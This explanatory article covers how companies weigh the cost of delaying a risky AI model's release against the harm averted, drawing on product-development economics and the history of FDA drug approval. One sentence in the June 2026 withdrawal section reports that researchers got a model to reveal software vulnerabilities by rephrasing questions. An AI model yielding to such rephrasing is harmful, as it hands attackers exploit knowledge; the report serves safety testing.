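# How organisations estimate the cost of delay when deciding whether to hold back a risky AI system

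## What does "the cost of delay" mean, and what is it weighed against?

The cost of delay is what someone loses because an action happens later than it could have. Product managers have long used the term for late projects. AI companies face a harder version of the problem because some of their systems may be dangerous. Typically, a company has a new model ready for release, but tests leave doubt about how much damage it could do, and the company must decide whether to release it or wait. Waiting gives engineers time to make the model safer, but the company loses sales, and customers, patients and researchers go without any benefits the model would have brought them. Whether to wait, and for how long, depends partly on how large the organisation judges that loss to be.

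OpenAI had such a model in September 2026. Tests described in *Path to Astra* placed the model, Astra, at "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level, and its rules called for stronger safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

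Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train some of the most capable AI models in existence. Their models typically go through pretraining, in which they learn from a vast body of text and other data, then further training, then use by the company's own staff, and finally release to customers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares policies that include timetables for testing, for example during training, before release and after release. At each of these points, a developer can make a go/no-go decision, which is a choice to proceed now or wait.

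### Rates, totals and benefits lost for good

The Project Management Institute's guide *Cost of Delay* defines the term to include lost revenue, lost opportunity, increased risk and loss of customers' respect. The cost can be expressed as a rate (per day, week or month) or as a total for the whole delay. If the rate is constant, the total is the rate multiplied by the length of the delay. If the rate changes, the total is the sum of the weekly costs. *Value of time/Cost of delay in R&D* (Mitchell, 2017) gives a rule of thumb of about £100,000 a week for a product with mature sales of £10 million a year and a gross margin of 50 per cent. At that rate, a ten-week delay would cost about £1 million.

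Some of the benefits that a delay appears to destroy are only postponed. If a customer waits a month for the new model to translate an archive, the company receives the same fee a month later and loses only the interest. If the customer gives the job to a competitor, the company loses the whole fee. The public's losses can also be temporary or permanent, with more at stake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and gives this as a reason for urgency about AI's medical benefits. A delay to a cure does no harm to people who fall ill after it arrives, but the loss is permanent for those who die waiting. Counting every late benefit as lost will therefore make an estimate of the cost of delay too high, while treating every loss as a postponement will leave out the worst losses.

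### What an organisation can hold back

"Delaying a model" can mean holding back its training, its internal use or its public release, and the costs differ.

In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wanted to strengthen security and improve alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and what people intend. Existing products stay on sale during such a hold, so the company loses no current revenue from it. The loss comes later, because the next model and everything built on it arrive later. That loss may be less than six weeks' worth if the company makes up time at a later stage.

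A hold on internal use mainly slows research, and customers might not notice it. For example, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). A hold on public release is the most visible of the three, because it stops paying customers from using a finished product.

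The harms differ too, and a hold at one stage may do nothing about a danger that arises at another. Keeping a model from the public does not prevent its theft or stop it from causing trouble inside the company. This is presumably why OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whatever its plans for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sorts its safeguards by research, internal deployment and external deployment.

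An organisation can sometimes choose a partial release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment decisions as settling whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. If a company releases a model only to hospitals at first, the cost of delay is the loss to everyone else.

### The basic test

Suppose that one harm dominates the decision, and that the organisation is willing to put a money value on it. It should wait if the expected harm averted by waiting is greater than the cost of the delay:

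(p0 − p1) × L > c × t

- p0 is the probability of the harm if the organisation goes ahead now.
- p1 is the probability of the same harm if it waits first and uses the time as planned.
- L is the size of the loss if the harm happens.
- c is the cost of delay as a rate, for example in dollars per week.
- t is the length of the delay, in the same unit of time.

The inequality comes from comparing two expected losses. Going ahead now has an expected loss of p0 × L, while waiting has an expected loss of p1 × L plus the certain cost c × t. Waiting is better when p1 × L + c × t is less than p0 × L, and rearranging the terms gives the inequality.

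p1 has to include harm that happens after the wait is over. A company that holds a model back for a month, changes nothing and then releases it has usually only postponed the risk, so p1 equals p0 and the left-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is above zero only if someone can lower the risk in the meantime. Amodei believes that developers can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how developers build and test a model and on whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

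Suppose a release is worth $50 million a week to a company. Holding it back for four weeks would let the company fix a weakness, cutting the chance of a $20 billion harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The cost of the delay is $50 million × 4, or $200 million. The expected harm averted is one percentage point of $20 billion, which is also $200 million. On these figures the company has no reason to prefer either course.

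The cost of delay and the expected harm averted are no longer equal if part of the revenue is only postponed. If half the customers would wait and spend the same $100 million four weeks later, the company loses only the interest on that money, which at 5 per cent a year is less than $400,000. The delay then costs about $100 million, half the expected harm it averts, so the company should wait.

This deliberately simple test counts a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 billion as equal to a certain loss of $200 million. Many people would disagree when the larger loss includes deaths or cannot be repaired. The test also leaves out option value (the extra value of waiting when the organisation will learn more and cannot undo the step) and the behaviour of rivals, who may release something similar in the meantime.

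### Private cost and social cost

So far the example has counted the whole $20 billion as the company's own loss, but a company would seldom bear all of it. If a model helps criminals shut down a hospital network, most of the damage falls on patients, hospitals and insurers. The private cost of an event is the loss to the deciding organisation, and its social cost is the loss to everyone, including that organisation.

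*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds this gap into a model of how AI laboratories release their systems. In the model, a private laboratory maximises its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ (chi) is the share of the harm that the laboratory counts as its own, whereas a social planner counts all of it. If χ is one tenth in the example, the company counts only $20 million of the $200 million in expected harm averted. The delay still costs $200 million, so the company goes ahead with the release. At $50 million a week, $20 million would justify a hold of less than three days.

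| Version of the example | Expected harm averted | Cost of four weeks' delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm counted, all revenue lost | $200 million | $200 million | Tie |
| All harm counted, half the revenue postponed | $200 million | about $100 million | Wait |
| One tenth of harm counted, all revenue lost | $20 million | $200 million | Go |
| One tenth of harm counted, half the revenue postponed | $20 million | about $100 million | Go |

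The law can affect χ. Amodei, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that AI companies should be liable for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. That rule would raise χ for a careless company. But a company that had taken reasonable care would still pay nothing, however large the damage, and even a careless one could not pay more than it owns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports liability of this kind but doubts that it can align the incentives by itself.

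The right-hand side of the test also has a private and a social version. When a customer switches to a rival's equally good model, the company loses a sale and society loses almost nothing. But a customer who would have paid $20 for something worth $200 to her loses far more from the delay than the company does. The company's own measure of c may therefore overstate or understate the social cost. Nor does a company's private interest always favour haste. Commey points out that a laboratory earns subscription revenue by keeping a model under its own control, so it may restrict access more than is good for society. The same laboratory might release too freely if an open release would undercut a competitor while strangers bore the harm from misuse.

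### False approval and false delay

An organisation can get a go/no-go decision wrong by approving something it should have stopped (a false approval) or by holding back something it should have allowed to go ahead (a false delay).

In the same example, with all harm counted, the company may have misjudged the risk. If the true probabilities are 6 per cent without the hold and 1 per cent with it, a four-week hold would avert $1 billion of expected harm at a cost of $200 million, so releasing at once is a false approval. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the hold would avert only $10 million of expected harm, so holding is a false delay that wastes $190 million. A needless four-week hold can cost at most $200 million here, whereas a false approval can lead to the full $20 billion loss. A stricter standard for release produces fewer false approvals but more false delays, so reducing both at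 once requires better tests.

Decisions about rare harms can't be sorted into these categories by what happened afterwards. With the original figures, 98 releases in 100 would have gone well without a hold, one would have gone badly even with a hold, and the hold would have prevented a disaster in the remaining one. In each of the other 99 cases, the company gives up $200 million without avoiding a disaster, but the decision to hold was equally sound in all 100.

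### Why c is easier to observe than p0, p1 or L

Companies estimate the cost of delay starting from figures they already keep. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), or roughly $1.3 billion a week. The $50 million in the example would be about 4 per cent of that weekly figure. Revenue differs from c because it includes sales that a delay would not affect and leaves out the expense of earning them. That expense matters for Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the same quarter, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Companies have several methods for estimating c from revenue, all of which can start from real sales data.

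Nothing comparable exists for the harm. In the papers for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). To turn such warnings into an amount, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm each success does. They do this once with AI assistance and once without, and take the difference. For cybercrime, they start from an estimated $500 billion in damage worldwide per year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The chance of success is no more certain, because the best public evidence comes from AI agents attacking a simulated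 corporate network rather than from real crime. They present their inputs as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to support any figure.

Those figures estimate the harm from a whole category of crime. Deciding whether to release a model requires a narrower estimate of how much a few weeks' work on that model would change the risk. That depends on facts that, as Commey notes, nobody has yet measured, such as how soon capable attackers could get an equivalent system elsewhere and how long defenders need to turn access to a model into working protection.

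Uncertainty this large can determine whether a delay is worthwhile. If L in the example is proportionally as uncertain as the cybercrime estimate, it lies anywhere between $4 billion and $40 billion. The expected harm averted is then between $40 million and $400 million, and the $200 million cost of the delay falls within that range. The cut in risk needed to justify the hold is c × t divided by L. That is half a percentage point if L is $40 billion, but five points if L is $4 billion, which is more than the 2 per cent risk the company started with. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, or to death or serious injury for more than 50 people. For a loss of $1 billion, a four-week delay at $50 million a week would be justified only if it lowered the risk by at least 20 percentage points.

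## How does a company put a price on a week of waiting?

A company's accounts don't record what it would have sold if it had launched on a different date. Donald Reinertsen, a consultant who wrote *The Principles of Product Development Flow*, uses a simple financial model to estimate it. The company forecasts the profit from a product over its whole life, forecasts it again with a different launch date, and takes the difference. Playbook, a vendor of project-planning tools, draws the two forecasts as curves of monthly income, so that the cost of delay is the difference between the areas under them.

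In an interview with Softhouse, a Swedish consultancy, Reinertsen advises companies to measure profit in the model the way their managers already do. For software, that means subtracting support costs, which grow with sales, and the cost of fixing bugs, which mostly does not. When the company subtracts one forecast from the other, any cost that doesn't depend on the launch date cancels out.

### Three ways a late launch can play out

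Suppose a product's weekly profit rises steadily from zero to $10 million over 20 weeks, stays there for 60 weeks, and falls steadily to zero over another 20. The product earns $800 million over those 100 weeks. The company is considering a ten-week delay.

If customers start and stop buying ten weeks later, the whole sales curve shifts and the company still earns its $800 million. It loses only ten weeks' interest on that money, which at 5 per cent a year is less than $8 million, or under $0.8 million for each week of delay.

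But some customers may have signed long contracts elsewhere by the time the product arrives. If losing them cuts profit by 10 per cent in every week of the product's life, the company loses $80 million, or $8 million per week of delay, plus a little interest.

The delay costs most when the product's life has a fixed end, such as the expiry of a patent or the arrival of a successor. Launching ten weeks late then leaves 90 weeks of sales. Sales still take 20 weeks to build up and 20 to decline, so the company loses ten weeks of peak sales at $10 million a week, or $100 million. A manager who looked only at the first ten weeks of planned sales would have put the loss at $25 million.

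| Effect of a ten-week delay | Profit over the product's life | Cost of the delay | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve moves later | $800 million | under $8 million (interest) | under $0.8 million |
| Profit 10 per cent lower for good | $720 million | $80 million | $8 million |
| Fixed end date | $700 million | $100 million | $10 million |

According to Playbook's history of the method, Reinertsen, then at the consulting firm McKinsey, wrote in 1983 that a six-month delay can cut a product's life-cycle profits by 33 per cent. The example with a fixed end date gives almost the same result, with a 26-week delay costing $260 million of the $800 million. But if the whole curve moves later, the same delay costs about $20 million, or 2.5 per cent. Reinertsen's figure is therefore a poor guide for a product whose market will still be there six months later.

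A delay also costs less when the company has an older version to sell. Mitchell, in a note for the Institute for Manufacturing, subtracts those sales from the cost but warns that the older product may already be in decline or earn a lower margin. If the old version brought in $6 million for each extra week on the market, the delay with a fixed end date would cost $4 million a week instead of $10 million.

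### How far do guesses differ?

Few product managers seem to make this calculation. *Price Your Time* (2026) repeats the consultant Don Reinertsen's estimate that roughly 85 per cent of them do not know the cost of delay for their projects. Reinertsen told Softhouse that when he asks members of one team to guess it, their answers typically differ by 50 to 1. He gathers these guesses in a workshop exercise, which *Don Reinertsen's Intuition Exercise* explains how to run, and not in a controlled study. A wide spread is still plausible, because the true values also vary widely. *Time-To-Market Is Not Free*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, gives a range from under $1,000 a day to more than $1 million a day in pre-tax profit.

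Softhouse's interviewer suggested asking how much a manager would pay a "magic consultant" to finish the work at once. Reinertsen rejected this shortcut because the answer would be another guess. If a week is worth $25,000, spending $500 on faster shipping or $10,000 on a consultant to save that week is a bargain, but a manager can't work out the $25,000 from either price.

### What a day's delay costs a drug company

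For three decades, the drug industry relied on a poor estimate that each day of delay cost a company $4 million or more in lost sales. People repeated it at conferences and in sales meetings. Getz (2024), in *How Much Does a Day of Delay in a Clinical Trial Really Cost?*, traces the figure to two 1993 calculations, one by the Office of Technology Assessment and one by the Boston Consulting Group. Both divided the expected annual revenue of a typical blockbuster drug by 365. In an interview for BioWorld's *The cost of delays in development and sales*, Getz recalls that vendors used the figure to tell drug companies that saving three days was worth $12 million.

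In *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development* (2024), Smith, DiMasi and Getz of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development used actual sales of 645 drugs launched since 2000. They adjusted sales for inflation and divided each drug's total by the number of days it had been selling. A day's sales came to about $500,000, an eighth of the $4 million figure.

*Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, a later white paper by the same researchers (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025), again used 645 drugs but put a day at about $800,000 rather than $500,000. The gap may be partly due to how the researchers treated the biggest sellers. Healthcare Economist (2024), a blog that summarised the journal article, reports that they removed drugs with sales more than two standard deviations from the mean. It also reports that 37.7 per cent of the drugs sold more than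 $1 million a day and 3.1 per cent more than $7 million. Those shares alone imply a mean above $560,000, so the $500,000 is probably either a median or a mean without the largest drugs. Whether a day is worth $500,000 or $800,000, the old figures were between five and ten times too high.

The Tufts researchers estimated the cost of running a trial separately, by dividing its budget by its length in days. For the journal article, they used 409 budgets to estimate a cost of about $40,000 a day for phase II and phase III trials, which test whether a drug works. Phase III trials, the largest, cost $55,716 a day, while phase I trials, the first in people, cost $7,829. Getz notes that these are direct costs and exclude the drug company's own staff and infrastructure. The direct cost of a day of a trial is less than a tenth of a day's sales.

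A drug's average daily sales are a rough measure of what a day's delay costs. The figure is too high because sales are not profit, but it may also be too low, because when approval comes late and the patent's expiry date stays the same, the company loses a day of peak sales rather than average sales. The researchers also found that average daily sales were lower for newer drugs, by $80,000 to $100,000 for each year. Some of that decline may reflect age, since a recently launched drug has had little time to get past its slow first months.

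### What a frontier developer would count

Anthropic's revenue of about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026 came from all its models, and holding back one would leave the others on sale. Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, estimates each model's share of spending from the bills of 70,000 customers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports Ramp's figures for July. Fable 5, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus models, accounted for 8.0 per cent of spending on the company's models, while the cheaper Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0 per cent. If those shares held for all of Anthropic's revenue, a week without a model like Fable 5 would reduce sales by about $100 million, and a week without one as popular as Opus 4.8 would reduce them by about $360 million.

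Many of those customers would use an older model in the meantime. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (fragments of text a model produces), twice the price of Opus, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). If every customer ran the same work on Opus, Anthropic would lose half the revenue, about $50 million a week.

The company also saves something by not serving the customers it loses, but how much depends on how it pays for computing. Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). It owes the committed money whether or not a particular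 model is on sale, so losing a customer saves it little.

But Anthropic was also short of chips in the third quarter, and spent $5.0 billion on computing bought at short notice at much higher prices. A developer in that position can use the chips freed by a delay to serve other customers, or can rent fewer chips, so the delay costs less than the lost sales.

If a developer has spare capacity, a delay leaves its chips idle while newer ones make them less valuable. If a $10 billion data centre has a useful life of five years, each idle week uses up about $38 million of its value. An estimate that already includes the full lost sales should not add this $38 million, because those sales would have paid for the chips. Engineers are paid whether or not the system is released, and during a safety hold some of them are doing the work that the hold was meant to allow. Their pay belongs in the cost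 of delay only if the hold keeps them from other useful work.

Time on the market matters more for AI models than for most products because successors arrive quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, a date that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records. If the Fable 5.1 date had stayed the same, holding Fable 5 back for three weeks would have cut its 12 weeks as the newest Fable model by a quarter.

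A hold on training could also delay the model's successors. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, or about 3 per cent a week. If all that growth had come a week later, third-quarter revenue would have been nearly $500 million lower. A one-week hold on a single model would probably cost less, since existing models produced part of the growth.

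If a delay drives customers away for good, the company loses their future spending too. Rijo reports a retention rate of about 900 per cent, which implies that customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending roughly nine times as much by September 2026. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous 12 months. Losing five of them for a year would cost at least $50 million in revenue, as much as the estimate above gives for a week without Fable 5. Perhaps the hardest part of the private cost to estimate is how many large customers would leave because of a short delay.

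Delay can also affect fundraising. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at between $70 and $78 each. Each $1 drop in the share price would have reduced the proceeds by about $800 million, equal to 16 weeks of losses at $50 million a week. Anthropic could have absorbed that, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. Any estimate of how a hold of a few weeks would affect the share price is guesswork, and a hold could raise the price by reassuring investors.

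### The June 2026 withdrawal

In 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 19 days. The Commerce Department issued the export-control order on 12 June, three days after the models' release. Reports in Fortune (2026) traced the order to Amazon researchers, who had found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

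Neither Anthropic nor any outside analyst appears to have published a figure for the revenue the company lost, but its overall revenue kept rising. Before the order, Anthropic had expected $10.9 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. It took in $11.6 billion, although the models were unavailable for most of the last three weeks of June. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Willison.

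The withdrawal may still have reduced revenue by an amount too small to notice in these figures. Second-quarter revenue averaged about $890 million a week. Assuming Fable 5's share would have been 8 per cent in June, as it was in July, 19 days without it would have reduced sales by about $190 million, or half that if customers switched to Opus. Either amount is less than 2 per cent of revenue in a quarter when revenue grew by 144 per cent.

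The closest available outside estimate comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that compared its forecasts from before and after the order. Its central forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because Anthropic's popular coding tool ran on models that the order did not affect. But its forecasts for unfavourable outcomes got worse. Before the order, FutureSearch gave a 10 per cent chance that Anthropic would be worth less than $750 billion 90 days after its share sale. That threshold fell to $627 billion after the order, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted it. FutureSearch also lowered the chance of a share sale before late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the central date in that forecast.

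There is little sign that customers left in large numbers. According to Willison, Anthropic told investors during the summer that 6,000 customers were each spending at least $100,000 a year. Rijo reports more than 11,900 at the end of September. The two counts may use different definitions, and neither shows how many customers would have joined without the interruption.

Rivals' gains are also hard to trace to the withdrawal. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35 per cent in the quarter to late August, but the *Financial Times* attributed the rise to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July, after Fable 5 had returned. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to weaker models, concerns about how Fable retains customers' data, and OpenAI's impressive Astra. He also mentions claims of a seasonal dip, but does not list the June withdrawal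 as a cause.

A voluntary hold could affect customers differently from the June shutdown, which everyone knew the government had ordered. If a company chose to wait and gave no end date, a customer planning a year's work might have more reason to sign with someone else. In either case, though, few customers would have come to depend on the model, because they had Fable 5 for only three days before the shutdown and would not yet have used a model held back before release.

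## What did the dispute over slow drug approval establish?

The estimates of $500,000 or $800,000 for a day's delay count only a drug company's lost sales. Economists and doctors have argued since the 1970s about how much such delays harm patients, and drug approval is the field with the longest record of comparing that harm with the harm that delay prevents. Most of the argument concerns the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States.

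The modern rules date from 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, the FDA weighed the danger of approving unsafe drugs against the danger of delaying life-saving ones, and chose to concentrate on checks before a drug goes on sale.

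### Drug lag

The time needed to develop a drug soon grew from a couple of years to most of a decade, a slowdown that critics called a "drug lag". An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the cost of developing a drug in 1976 at $24 million, at least ten times the figure for the early 1960s.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, used the term "drug lag" for the extra time that American patients waited for drugs already on sale abroad. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 attack on slow ethics reviews, credits him with documenting a systematic delay in the United States compared with other developed countries. That lag has since reversed, at least in comparison with Germany. *Availability of New Medicines in the US and Germany* (Blankart, Naci and Chandra, 2022) compared 599 approvals between 2004 and 2018. Of the new medicines approved in either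 country, 92 per cent were available in the United States and 80 per cent in Germany, where the median approval took four months longer.

This kind of lag is easy to measure because it requires only two approval dates. But a late drug harms patients only if it is better than what they already have, and the dates don't show that. They also leave out drugs that never arrive. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* reports that the median wait for Japan to approve a children's cancer drug after US approval fell from 48.9 months for drugs approved before 2017 to 21.1 months for later ones. Yet the gap between the two countries was widening, because many of the drugs approved in the United States had not been approved for children in Japan.

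### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the American slowdown. He used the years before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs companies would have launched under the old law, and treated the shortfall as the effect of the new one. By his count, companies launched an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He valued the missing drugs by consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay above the price. He weighed this loss against the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that did not work.

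He found that the law had saved patients little of that money, because the share of new drugs that were ineffective had not fallen. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, reports a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in preventable sickness and death, or about $6 million to $8 million a week. Milton Friedman publicised the findings in Newsweek. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes policy-makers' response to such estimates as "exceedingly chilly".

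A fall in new drugs after 1962 does not prove that the law caused it, because companies might have run short of promising compounds at about the same time. Later researchers therefore used the British industry, which had its own rules, as a control.

Consumer surplus is also a doubtful measure here. Congress had demanded proof that drugs work because it did not trust doctors and patients to find out for themselves. If they couldn't tell which drugs worked, they would have paid for useless ones too, and Peltzman's method would count some of that spending as a benefit the law had destroyed. An article in *Reason* predicted that the FDA would defend itself on this ground.

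Peltzman also considered how much two more years of testing would help by preventing a "typical" disaster such as thalidomide. The answer depends heavily on what counts as typical. If one disaster in twenty is a hundred times worse than the rest, it causes most of the harm, and a calculation based on an ordinary disaster will leave that harm out.

### Who gets the blame

Critics of the FDA often argue that it is slow because it gets more blame for approving bad drugs than for delaying good ones. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, gives the best-known version of this argument. When the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can identify some of the victims and report how they died. When it holds back a good one, people also die, but nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. The piece calls these deaths an "invisible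 graveyard". An agency that wants to avoid blame will therefore prefer wrongly delaying a drug to wrongly approving one. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful failures to act, may push it the same way.

Suppose that another year of testing would lead to 500 deaths among waiting patients and prevent an expected 100 deaths from side effects. An agency that counted every death equally would approve the drug now. An agency that counted only a tenth of the deaths among waiting patients would compare 50 with 100 and keep testing. An AI company that counts only part of the harm to others makes the opposite mistake and releases its system too early.

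The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also says that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious. Fear of blame gives the agency a motive to wait too long, but proving that it does requires working out how long it should wait.

### A separate threshold for each disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tried to do this for the statistical test that a drug must pass. In a typical trial, half the patients take the drug and half take a placebo or the existing treatment. Researchers summarise the difference between the groups in a number called Z, which is larger when the treated patients' advantage is harder to explain by chance. The usual cut-off is 1.96. A useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of scoring above that by luck, and this chance is called the false-approval rate.

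An earlier version of the work, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the calculation in detail. It starts from an even chance that the drug works, and assumes that a drug that does not work has harmful side effects. The expected harm from a trial and the decision that follows it is then:

½ × (α × N × s + n × s) + ½ × (β × N × d + n × γ × N × d)

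- α is the chance of approving the drug if it does not work.
- β is the chance of rejecting the drug if it does work.
- N is the number of people with the disease.
- n is the number of patients in each half of the trial.
- s is the harm that side effects do to each patient.
- d is the harm to each patient of going without a drug that works.
- γ is the share of a working drug's benefit that patients lose for each extra person in each half of the trial.

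The first bracket covers a drug that does not work. It harms the patients who take it in the trial, and everyone with the disease if the FDA approves it. The second bracket covers a drug that works. Its last term is a cost of delay, because larger trials take longer and everyone with the disease has to wait. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each half takes away 4 per cent of the benefit that patients would lose if the drug never arrived.

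They took s and d from a national study of disease in 2010. For d, they added the number of deaths from a disease to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Side effects of medical treatment in general scored 0.07, and they used that score as s for every drug.

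The last step is to find the trial size and cut-off that make the expected harm as small as possible. For a trial of a given size, the best cut-off is:

x/2 − ln(d/s)/x

Here x is the average Z for a working drug. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the logarithm would be zero and the cut-off would lie halfway between zero, the average for a useless drug, and x. When the disease is worse than the side effects, the cut-off is lower.

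For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each half, which makes x about 2.83. The disease is about ten times as harmful as the side effects, and dividing the natural logarithm of that ratio by x gives 0.82. Subtracting this from half of x, or 1.42, gives a cut-off of about 0.60. The published figure, from unrounded inputs, is 0.587. A useless drug would pass that test 27.9 per cent of the time.

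| Disease | Severity (d) | Patients in each half of the trial | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The best rate was above 2.5 per cent for 20 of the 25 diseases examined and below it for the other five. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

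These results support only part of the blame argument. The usual standard is much too strict for the deadliest diseases, as the argument predicts, but slightly too lax for diabetes and prostate cancer. A simpler explanation is that the FDA applies the same standard to every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the conventional error rates to manufacturing, where rejecting a good batch of products does far less damage than rejecting a cure. Their method does not always favour speed. Its best trial for prostate cancer is nearly twice as large as a conventional trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting the same effect, which needs 1,345 patients in each group.

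The thresholds are also sensitive to the starting assumptions. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60 per cent chance of working instead of 50, the best false-approval rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent, so more than half of useless drugs would pass. The calculation also assumes that companies would submit the same drugs whatever the threshold. If they knew that weak drugs would often pass, they might submit more of them, which would lower the chance that any given drug works and call for a stricter test.

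### Faster review, paid for by fees

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992 to speed up FDA drug reviews. Companies paid a fee for each application, at first up to $100,000, and the FDA used the money to hire staff. In return, the FDA accepted review targets of six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later 10, for the rest. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

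Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated what patients and companies gained from the FDA's user fees. They used 662 approvals from 1979 to 2002 to estimate how much later each drug would have arrived without the fees. Review times had already been falling, so they credited the fees only with the faster decline after 1992. They used the sales of 284 drugs to value the earlier arrival at between $18 billion and $31 billion. They then divided this by the dollar value of a year of life to get 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, rather than measuring how long patients lived.

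To estimate the harm, they assumed that the fees were to blame for every new drug approved after 1992 and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and that those drugs had no benefit. Even on those assumptions, the loss was about 56,000 life-years, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the gain. Both before and after the law, 2 to 3 per cent of drugs were withdrawn.

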